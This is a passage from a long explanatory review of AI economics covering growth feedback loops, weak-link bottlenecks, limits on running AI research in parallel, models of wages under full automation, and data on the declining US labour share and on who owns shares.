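That would leave people with an eighth of output to live on. If better technology reduced the capital needed for each dollar of output to $1, investing 35% of output would be enough. Very fast growth therefore requires either machines that produce much more per dollar than today's or people willing to put off most of their consumption.

Investment in AI has recently grown much faster than output, but most of the money has come from outside the loop. A simulation that extended this trend for years would implicitly assume that investors keep funding AI long before it earns enough to repay them.

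Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation that anyone can run online, treats investment as a decision instead of fixing it in advance. It has three linked parts:

1. Spending on chips, factories and research increases effective compute, which is the amount of computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.
2. More effective compute for training increases the share of tasks that AI can do. More for inference increases the number of AI workers available for those tasks.
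3. AI workers, people and other capital produce output, and some of the output goes back into AI.

The model's user chooses how much compute full automation needs, how easily AI can substitute for people, how much it costs to expand quickly, and how efficient hardware can eventually become. Growth can accelerate in the model because higher output pays for more AI, and more AI raises output. When this happens depends mainly on these inputs, and the model can't be used to check whether they are right. For example, assuming that full automation needs a thousand times more compute makes the takeoff much later.

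The investment decisions are the least realistic part of *GATE*. A single planner chooses them to give people as much consumption as possible over time. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly what AI will be able to do, so it can invest heavily in AI years before the technology pays off. Real investors might demand revenue sooner, or they might build too much. *GATE* has optional settings for a planner who is uncertain and for one who ignores some of the wider benefits of research, and both would normally reduce investment.

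*GATE* also assumes that more compute steadily lets AI do more kinds of tasks. It doesn't distinguish between manual and mental work, so it will predict growth too early if robots turn out to need something other than compute, such as better hands. It leaves out new tasks for people and shortages of training data. But it also ignores technological progress outside AI, which makes its growth forecasts too low.

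### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for expecting slow change. It treats production as a chain of tasks, in which a huge improvement in one task achieves little if the others stay the same. A restaurant with an unlimited supply of menus can't serve more dinners until it has more cooks. This means the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below 1. The paper uses 0.3, based on studies of substitution between capital and labour, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those values are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because they also reflect firms replacing people with machines within a task.

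Suppose AI could do a set of tasks in unlimited amounts for free. If those tasks now make up a share *s* of GDP and the elasticity is *σ*, output would rise by this factor:

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

| What becomes free and unlimited | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All mental work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

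The figures in the first column are surprisingly low, partly because the formula treats everyone whose work AI takes over as idle. If those people moved to the remaining tasks and raised output there by half, free mental work would increase total output by nearly 80%, instead of 19%, at an elasticity of 0.3. *GATE* has settings for both extremes, in which workers who lose their tasks either all move to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good. The real outcome is probably somewhere in between, because some workers, such as a 55-year-old accountant, may not want to retrain for a job as different as an electrician's.

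Computers are an example of a weak-link effect. According to Jones and Tonetti, a computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of business income that goes to computers and related technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew.

This is a serious problem for the explosion condition, which assumes that AI's weight in each sector stays the same however plentiful AI becomes. That is true only if the elasticity between tasks is 1. Suppose AI accounts for 20% of the value of hardware research, which puts the sum exactly at the threshold. If AI's output then doubled relative to people's and the elasticity were 0.3, AI's share of the value would fall to about 5%, and the sum to about 0.24. The loop would therefore weaken as AI became more plentiful, unless AI kept taking over new tasks.

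The scenario in which AI does all software research is less vulnerable, because no human tasks remain in that sector to become a bottleneck. But its sum would fall from 1.33 back towards 1 as AI's weight in the other sectors shrank.

### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti also use weak links to explain past growth. Between 1950 and 2023, productivity in US private business grew by about 1.2% a year. (This is total factor productivity, the growth in output that having more workers and equipment doesn't explain.) They split it into a baseline and an extra gain from machines that improve faster than people:

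productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

They then work out what would have happened if machines had improved just as quickly but firms had never used them for tasks that people still did in 1950. The old machine tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvements in machines would have had little effect. About 87% of the productivity growth would have disappeared. Past growth therefore depended on a steady supply of new tasks for machines to take over. This supports the idea that improving AI at a fixed set of tasks won't be enough.

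The 87% figure depends heavily on an uncertain measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the important tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each task was in different decades. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the estimated advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the result would almost disappear. The lists also include only tasks that were already done in 1950. They leave out newer human tasks such as managing a website, so they probably exaggerate how much of the economy is now automated.

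Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that average US income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that electricity, engines, computers and the internet never permanently raised that rate. Growth might have slowed without these inventions, and AI may be the next one to keep it at 2%. Jones considers this possible but pessimistic. None of the earlier inventions could do research by itself, so they are a weak guide to what happens if AI can.

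### An explosion, but a slow one

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate typical of US business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

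Jones presented updated simulations in May 2026, in which growth in the fast version reaches 13% by 2040.

Long-run growth depends on whether AI could eventually do everything. If it could, growth would explode. If AI could never do a small share of essential work, such as caring for a confused patient at night, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at that work, which is 0.5% a year in the model. In the slower version, the two outcomes are almost identical for the next 75 years, so governments and workers may have to make their plans long before economic data show which one is coming.

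Even in this model, weak links don't guarantee slow growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of feedback that, like the sum in the explosion condition, makes growth explosive when it exceeds 1. The measure is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but reaching that rate would take far longer than a century. Because 0.95 is so close to the threshold, a small error in the estimated rate of past automation could put the slow version above 1.

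Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links are the main reason economists expect so much less from AI than people in the industry do. But both sides could accept this model and still disagree by a factor of ten about growth in 2040, because they expect automation to advance at very different speeds.

### How fast would automation have to be?

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The model of Jones and Tonetti gives a rough idea of how fast that is. As long as machines improve quickly enough to keep capital's share of income steady, growth in output per person is about:

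growth = 0.5% + *x* / (1 − *σ*)

Here *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 0.5% is how quickly people improve at their own tasks. Each newly automated task lets people concentrate on fewer bottlenecks. With an elasticity of 0.3:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth in output per person |
| --- | --- |
| 1.7% (US business since 1950) | 2.9% |
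| 4% (roughly the computer industry) | 6.2% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 21% | About 30% |

Actual growth since 1950 was lower than the first row, because other changes reduced it by an estimated 0.6 points a year.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. According to the formula, growth that fast would require AI and robots to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, 12 times the historical rate.

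Work done on a computer might be automated quickly. In less than a year, AI became able to do about 14% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index that it previously couldn't do. If the whole economy automated at that rate, output per person would grow by about 20% a year. But the index measures what AI can do rather than what clients have stopped paying people for, and it excludes physical work. As Jones points out, people still do most of the driving more than 20 years after self-driving cars raced in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

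Automation seems to be moving fastest in AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share may have been tiny to begin with, so its growth is weak evidence of how much of the research AI does. Cunningham and colleagues also note that labour is only part of the cost of research, so doubling what each researcher can do doesn't double the amount of research.

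*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies the weak-link argument to AI research. Lasting acceleration requires AI software to become both more efficient and more capable. If efficiency improves but the share of research that only people can do shrinks too slowly, that human work limits progress even as the number of AI researchers grows. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, which isn't enough to sustain steady progress as ideas get harder to find.

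Jones expects people to remain important in research for some time, because a computer can invert a matrix instantly but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. This argument has weakened since models began choosing their own approaches to open mathematical problems, though deciding what is worth studying may be harder to automate.

### Can millions of AI researchers work at once?

Even if AI could do every research task, adding more AI researchers might stop helping. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second identical research team would only repeat the first team's discovery, whereas a second identical factory doubles the number of cars made. Extra researchers help only if they can split the work into different parts, do them at the same time and combine the results.

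In growth models, researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number might speed up progress by only 50%. Each further doubling then speeds it up by another 50%, without limit. Trammell, who now heads economics at Epoch AI, thinks the lack of a limit is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design a change, test it, and learn from the result before trying the next one.

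Suppose an AI research project takes one researcher 100 days, and 10 of those days consist of steps that must happen in order. Ten researchers who split the other 90 days of work perfectly would finish in 19 days. A thousand would need just over 10 days, and a million would hardly be any faster. To finish in under 10 days, they would have to shorten the sequence itself, for example with a faster chip for training runs or a simulator that replaces a slow physical test.

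Trammell calls improvements that let more researchers work at once "parallelization technology". Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. The outcome depends on how fast this technology improves:

| Parallelization technology improves | What happens once AI does all the research |
| --- | --- |
| At least as fast as research effort grows | Growth explodes, as in the standard models |
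| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | Growth explodes, but later |
| Only fast enough to support steady growth | Growth may be higher, but doesn't keep accelerating |

This weakens one of the main arguments for an explosion. AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, and in a standard model that is enough to show that automated research would accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, this condition is still necessary but not enough. Past data can't show whether research would keep accelerating, because the number of human researchers never grew fast enough to reach the limit.

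AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since copies start with the same knowledge and can read each other's code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together, which would raise the limit without removing it. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a much smaller group of people with different backgrounds. Later models could be more varied. They could also be better researchers individually, which would speed up progress even if their number didn't grow.

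Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and mainly questions forecasts of when it will happen. Nobody has measured the limit well. Trammell suggests testing it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. If 10,000 agents made little more progress than 1,000, forecasts based on millions of AI researchers would look much too optimistic, at least with current methods of coordination.

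### Research or paid work?

How AI companies divide their chips between research and paying customers also matters. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds that moving a constant share of AI researchers to other work would only delay an explosion driven by research alone. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, moving half of them doubles the time the explosion takes.

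Growth can avoid becoming explosive if companies use a rising share of their AI workers for other purposes. With the paper's central estimates, growth would become steady if that share were 47% once AI was ten times as capable as today, and 85% once it was a thousand times as capable. Strong demand from paying customers could raise the share without anyone intending to prevent explosive growth, because each improvement in AI would make paid work more attractive.

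However, the calculation leaves out the investment loop. If a company moves half its chips to serving customers, it may soon be able to buy more chips for research.

### Would GDP figures show an acceleration?

Official statistics may be slow to show faster growth. Epoch AI estimates that US GDP growth has been about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported, because the figures miss most of Nvidia's US income. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but pays other companies, mostly in Asia, to make them, so statisticians find it hard to work out which country the income belongs to. Epoch AI thinks the gap could widen to 2 percentage points by 2028, about as much as US income per person usually grows in a year.

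A boom in data centre construction would also raise reported growth for a few years, even if the AI inside did nothing valuable, because GDP includes the cost of constructing a data centre whether or not anybody later uses it. Rising output per hour in industries that use AI, such as law, insurance and drug development, would be better evidence that the loop is speeding up the economy.

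## What would people earn if AI could do all work?

If the feedback loop ran far enough, AI and machines might do every task that employers now pay people to do. People could still earn wages, because chips would still cost money and a person who did some of the work would free chips for other uses. In most economic models, the share of income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero, but wages rise in some models and fall in others. The result depends mainly on whether technology improves fast enough to make up for shortages of land, energy and anything else in fixed supply.

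### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes two assumptions. The first is that every kind of work can be done with some finite amount of compute. Restrepo calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI). The amount may be so large that nobody would use AI for the job, and for physical work it includes the energy and machines the AI needs. The second is that the stock of compute keeps growing without limit.

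The model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work grows too, or its price rises without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics and science as examples. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or academic economics. These examples are guesses, since whether work is a bottleneck depends on what people will want in future.

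Compute eventually does all the bottleneck work, because growth would stall if people still did part of it. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because the compute needed to replace them earns more elsewhere.

An invented example shows what this does to pay. Suppose a meal takes an hour of farming and an hour of cooking. A person can do either, so someone working alone makes half a meal an hour. AI needs one chip for an hour to replace an hour of cooking, and nine chips for an hour to replace an hour of farming. Chips working alone therefore need ten chip-hours per meal, and each extra chip adds a tenth of a meal an hour. A person who farms frees nine chips, which adds 0.9 meals. Once there is more than one chip per person:

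meals per hour = 0.1 × chips + 0.9 × people

| Chips per person | Meals per hour, per person | Wage (meals per hour) | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 100.9 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000.9 | 0.9 | 0.0009% |

If the farmer asked for one meal an hour, the employer would rent nine chips for 0.9 meals instead, so the cost of replacement compute caps the wage. People who do supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than their cap, because employers would otherwise have automated the work.

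In today's economy, better equipment usually raises wages because each worker produces more with it. In Restrepo's model, output becomes the sum of what compute and people produce, so adding compute doesn't make people more productive. Wages stay positive but no longer rise with output.

The labour share can't exceed people's share of all the computing power in the economy, counting each person as the compute that would replace them. Restrepo uses estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^54 for all the chips the economy might eventually have. Eight billion brains would do roughly 10^25 to 10^28 operations a second. Restrepo's figure of 10^18 is for one brain, though *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives it as the total for all human brains.

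The world's 15 million H100-equivalents could perform about 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second at the start of 2026. If that stock keeps growing 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, it will match the low estimate of the combined computing power of all human brains in about five to seven years and the high estimate in 11 to 14. If AI could do all work by then, labour's share of income would be at most half and falling.

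### The cap in dollars

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 an hour for one in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. If AI needs *c* operations a second to do a person's work, then:

highest hourly wage = $2.74 × *c* / 10^15

| Operations per second needed | Cap at $2.74 per chip | Algorithms need a tenth as many | Chips also cost half as much |
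| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^15 | $2.74 | $0.27 | $0.14 |
| 10^16 | $27.40 | $2.74 | $1.37 |
| 10^17 | $274 | $27.40 | $13.70 |
| 10^18 | $2,740 | $274 | $137 |

The brain estimates therefore imply wages ranging from too low for almost anyone in a rich country to accept to higher than almost anyone earns. AI also doesn't have to imitate a brain. GPT-5 needed roughly 4 to 20 trillion operations a second to write 35 tokens a second, which would cost 1 to 6 cents an hour on H100s running at full speed.

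Actual AI workers cost far more than that. An agent running Claude Fable 5 costs around $50 an hour, partly because slow memory keeps chips from calculating at full speed and partly because the price also covers research and profit. So the price of finished AI work is a better guide to the cap than a count of operations. For a plumber, the cap would also include the cost of renting a robot.

The price of chips depends on how useful they are, which the table doesn't account for. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen by 40% as demand for AI outgrew the supply of chips. By late November the newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A B200 does a little more than twice as many operations per hour as an H100, so the calculation an H100 does in an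 hour costs about $4.20 on a B200.

Sarı finds in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median rental price for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while the price for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Some of that rise came from better chips joining the newest group.

Better algorithms also affect the price of chips. Suppose AI in the meal example becomes ten times as efficient at both cooking and farming. Each chip then makes ten times as many meals and rents for ten times as much, so the farmer still earns 0.9 meals an hour. But if AI improves only at farming, so that it needs one chip instead of nine to match the farmer, a meal takes two chip-hours and the farmer's wage drops to 0.5 meals an hour. Better AI therefore lowers pay in a trade if it improves more at that trade than at other work.

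### Do people always have a comparative advantage?

Noah Smith gives the best-known argument for optimism in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Someone who is worse than others at everything still has a comparative advantage in the work where they are least far behind. In Smith's example, an appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and one with a human doctor is worth $200, but the compute used for the AI appointment could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. The compute should therefore go to engineering, and the human doctor should see the patients.

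This logic holds as long as compute is scarce. It also appears in Restrepo's model, where people farm because AI is relatively worst at farming. But Restrepo points out that a large enough producer doesn't have to specialise. When a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge country can make both goods, and its costs then determine the prices of both.

The same would happen in Smith's example once AI ran out of engineering worth $2,000 an hour. It would start seeing patients too, and an hour of compute would earn the same in either job. A human doctor who does a fifth as much work per hour as the AI would earn a fifth as much. Comparative advantage determines which job the doctor should do, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays well. The doctor would earn $400 an hour if compute earned $2,000, but only $4 if compute earned $20.

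Smith expects compute to keep its value, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI. The model contradicts this, because with technology fixed, adding compute never makes each unit more valuable, and the value of a unit eventually settles at a constant. That value can rise only if technology improves.

In 2026 Smith clarified that the argument holds only if something limits AI but not people, such as a shortage of chips or a law restricting how much land and energy data centres can use. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but the city land under their stables and their keepers' time became more valuable in other uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than they used to, and that no economic law ensures there will be as many jobs as people who want one.

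### Would workers as a group be better off?

Restrepo argues that total wages can't be lower after AGI than before it. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, moving them there can't raise total output, so they must already earn at least as much outside it. In the meal example, they earn 0.9 meals an hour instead of 0.5.

The argument fails if the zone needs land that AI companies also want. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that wages and land rents combined would still rise, so people as a group would not lose if they owned the land.

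In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that today's workers don't start from a world without automation. The meal example supports them. Suppose AI can already cook but can't farm, and chips are plentiful. Chips then earn almost nothing, and a farmer earns a whole meal an hour. Once AI can farm, the wage falls to 0.9 meals an hour if it takes nine chips to replace a farmer, or 0.5 if it takes only one. Workers end up no worse off than before any automation, but they may lose up to half their current pay.

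In Restrepo's account of the transition, if a shortage of compute holds automation back, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the need for better algorithms holds it back instead, employers automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and a group of workers takes a sudden pay cut when it loses its last task. Until then, scarcity can make the group's work very well paid. Lichtenberg gives the example of American construction workers, who earn an average of $81,800 a year on data-centre projects, about 32% more than on other sites.

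Lichtenberg thinks the present looks like the second kind of transition, but high chip rents suggest that a shortage of compute is also holding back some automation. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, since AI can't do some tasks and is too expensive for others.

They also question whether compute will grow as Restrepo assumes. Ordinary processors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. They cite research which found that, for many tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Language models have become cheaper much faster, by about 13-fold a year at a fixed test score. Slower progress would delay Restrepo's outcome but wouldn't change it unless compute stopped growing.

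Another objection is to the assumption that doubling both compute and people doubles the value of output. This could fail if materials such as rare-earth minerals run short. It could also fail because consumers buy different things as they get richer and compete for some goods that nobody can mass-produce, such as the house with the best view. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that employers would keep paying workers the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

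### Wages that rise before they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study how wages would change as the economy moves towards full automation. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over the tasks needing the least computation first. Machines can replace people one for one in those tasks, while people still do the rest.

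With ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, their formula gives these results:

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

At first, machines do some tasks in large amounts and people concentrate on the others, so output and wages both rise. Later, too many people compete for the remaining tasks, and wages fall. Once 91% of tasks are automated, so few are left for people that some have to work alongside machines, and everyone earns what a machine would earn in their place. Most of the fall in wages comes in the last fifth of the process.

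More capital postpones the collapse. With 100 units per worker, it would be complete only when machines could do 99% of tasks. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, and Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks a year, forever | They grow by about 2% a year |
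| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

In the first scenario, there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, so machines never automate all of them. Wages still eventually collapse if the share of tasks left to people shrinks faster than capital grows. With the paper's numbers, capital grows by 18% a year in the long run, which is extremely fast. If it could grow by only 5% a year, automating more than 5% of the remaining tasks each year would be enough to make wages collapse. Recent progress on the Remote Labor Index, about 14% a year, falls between these two rates, though few parts of the economy are changing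 that fast.

These results assume that all workers have the same skills. When Korinek and Suh let skills vary, a shrinking group who can do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

### Work that customers want a person to do

Some customers care who does the work. Korinek and Suh call the work of priests, judges and lawmakers "nostalgic jobs", because society may keep humans in these roles even after machines can do them equally well. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, suggests first that the "relational sector", where people pay partly for contact with another person, will stay scarce.

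If people always spent 5% of their income on human service, wages would keep growing with the economy. Suppose output per person grows from 100 to 10,000 while the labour share falls from 60% to 5%. The average wage then rises from 60 to 500. This requires people to keep spending 5% of their income on human service as it gets more expensive relative to everything else. If they switch to AI entertainment and AI carers when the price goes up, the share shrinks and may eventually vanish. In economists' terms, the share does not shrink if the elasticity of substitution between human and AI service is 1 or less.

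Restrepo doubts that customers would keep insisting on human workers. An AI therapist, for example, might match the best in the world, know the patient perfectly and always be available. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for any missing human touch, so the cap on wages would still apply, although it might be high. This is plausible for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less convincing for sport. Thompson and colleagues point out that people watch athletes because the athletes are human, so no amount of compute can provide the same thing.

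A few services require a person by definition. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Benzell thinks labour's share of income will very probably fall a long way within a century of AGI, perhaps to between 5% and 20%, but he puts the chance of it falling below 1% at less than 10%.

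Korinek and Suh give two reasons why even nostalgic jobs might disappear. People may find it hard to justify human judges if AI judges are clearly fairer, and robots may become so lifelike that customers can't tell them from people. A government could instead reserve work for people by law. In one of their simulations, a planner who wants the fastest wage growth starts holding back automation after 14 years. Wages then keep growing, but the economy eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

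### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages could fall too low to buy enough food. In the short run, companies may be able to add AI workers much faster than they can add railways, factories and other equipment. In a standard growth model where two thirds of income goes to labour, wages fall by 54% if AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten while the equipment stays the same. Wages recover if the equipment also grows tenfold.

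Land doesn't grow, however, and investment can raise the supply of energy and minerals only up to a point. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income, even their business-as-usual scenario turns bad. Wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines. Technology stands still in that simulation apart from automation itself. The same 10% share gives a rough idea of how much other technological progress full automation would need:

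| Growth in compute | Wage if technology stands still | Technology needed to keep the wage steady |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | −21% | 1.26 times as productive |
| 1,000-fold | −50% | Twice as productive |
| 1,000,000-fold | −75% | Four times as productive |

After full automation, the effect of more compute on wages depends on whether any essential resource is in fixed supply. In Restrepo's basic model none is, and more compute does not lower wages. If one is, wages fall unless technology raises productivity by about 0.1% for every 1% of growth in compute. The required improvement is larger if the fixed resource's share of income rises as it becomes scarcer.

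A 0.1% requirement seems easy to meet while research still yields improvements. Davidson and colleagues assume in their explosion model that 1% more general research eventually raises output by 0.53%. In Restrepo's version with automated science, technology improves in step with compute, so wages grow indefinitely even as labour's share of income approaches zero. Korinek and Suh also find that automated research can lift wages again after they collapse.

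Barnett expects this to last for years but not forever, because physical laws limit how productive anything can become. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress runs out, more AI workers competing for the same land and energy would push wages down again. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence because the population shrank when people couldn't eat. If AI can do all the work, wages could fall as low as the cost of powering an AI worker, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

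In an Epoch AI essay, Barnett estimates a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The argument about physical limits gives little support to those dates, since 1% growth for a century would multiply productivity by only 2.7. The forecast relies more on AI workers outnumbering the equipment available to them, or on AI research using up the possible discoveries very quickly. Benzell gives a 70% chance that average wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are now, but this forecast and Barnett's are both personal guesses.

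If wages fell below subsistence, people would not necessarily starve, because they could also live on investments, government payments or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse. Their optimism depends on most people getting a share of the income from AI. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company trying to automate work.

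## Who gains and who loses?

Workers' share of US income has been falling for more than 25 years, and most of the fall came before AI could have caused it. If AI takes over much more paid work, the owners of AI and other companies will probably gain further, and so will customers who get cheaper services. People who lose their jobs and countries that export office work but own few chips have the most to lose.

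### Labour's share of US income

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that this is the first time the share has fallen below half since records began in 1929.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a different measure, which covers non-farm businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. The figures below come from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and Crosby (2026), *A new low for American workers*.

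| Period | Labour share (BLS) |
| --- | --- |
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| Most of the time since 2010 | 54–57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The share has fallen by 11.1 percentage points since 2000. It was somewhere between 54% and 57% when ChatGPT came out, so about 60% to 90% of the fall had already happened by then.

In a November speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described the latest part of the decline in workers' share of US income as particularly steep. AI could have contributed to it. But Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that the chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon thinks recent productivity gains predate AI. If so, AI is unlikely to explain much of the change in who received those gains.

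Part of the long decline also comes from the way the government measures wages and profits. Goldman Sachs economist Abhay Duggirala attributes about 3 points of the 7.5-point fall since the 1990s to this effect, according to *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* (Lichtenberg, 2026). For example, a 1986 tax reform led many business owners to report income as profit instead of wages.

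Another of these effects will grow with the data-centre boom. Suppose a company produces $100 of output a year, pays $60 in wages and has equipment that loses $10 in value. Its official labour share is 60%, and workers get two thirds of the $90 left after it replaces the lost value. If the company switches to equipment that loses $16 a year, workers could still get two thirds of the remaining $84, or $56, but the official share would fall to 56%. AI chips lose value quickly, so they can lower the official share even if their owners gain nothing at workers' expense.

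Duggirala considers the other 4.5 points real and attributes them mostly to higher profit margins, automation and workers' weaker bargaining power. At today's output, a labour share 4.5 points higher would raise average pay by about 8.5%, although output might be lower without the automation.

### Who owns the companies?

If more income goes to capital, the effect on inequality depends on who owns the capital. The wealthiest tenth of US households held nearly three quarters of all wealth in 2025 and the bottom half held about 2%, according to the Federal Reserve survey cited in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

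Ownership of shares is more concentrated still. Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel give the distribution for 2023 in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025. The last column below shows what each group would gain if AI raised the value of these shares by an average of $10,000 per household:

| Households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stocks | Gain per household |
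| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom half | 1% | $200 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $1,500 |
| Next 9% | 39% | About $43,000 |
| Top 1% | 54% | $540,000 |

In the Federal Reserve's survey, the second group's share is 17%, which would raise its gain to about $4,250 per household. The top 1% would still gain over 100 times as much. In 2022, 42% of Americans had no shares at all. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that 19% of families own shares directly, and that the typical family among them has $30,000 worth.

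Ordinary savers can't invest as easily in private companies as in public ones. Trammell and Patel calculate that private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and they expect AI to push it higher. When much of a company's value lies in secret technology, only large investors can afford to investigate it before they buy.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 weakens this point a little, since anyone with a brokerage account can now buy its shares. But its founders, early employees and private investors received the gains from its growth before the listing. OpenAI is still private, though savers own a little of it indirectly through public companies that have invested in it, such as Microsoft.

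### What happens to people who lose their jobs?

Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). They returned to full-time work about five weeks later than other displaced workers if they were 35 or over, and three weeks later if they were younger. The younger workers also went through fewer temporary jobs and were less likely to need a second job alongside the new one.

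These are early results. The survey recorded who was working in January 2026, when hardly anyone who had lost a job in 2025 could have been out of work for a full year, so the one-year figure must rely on very few people or on a projection. The group also includes people laid off for reasons other than AI. Some of them may have struggled simply because companies were hiring few office workers.

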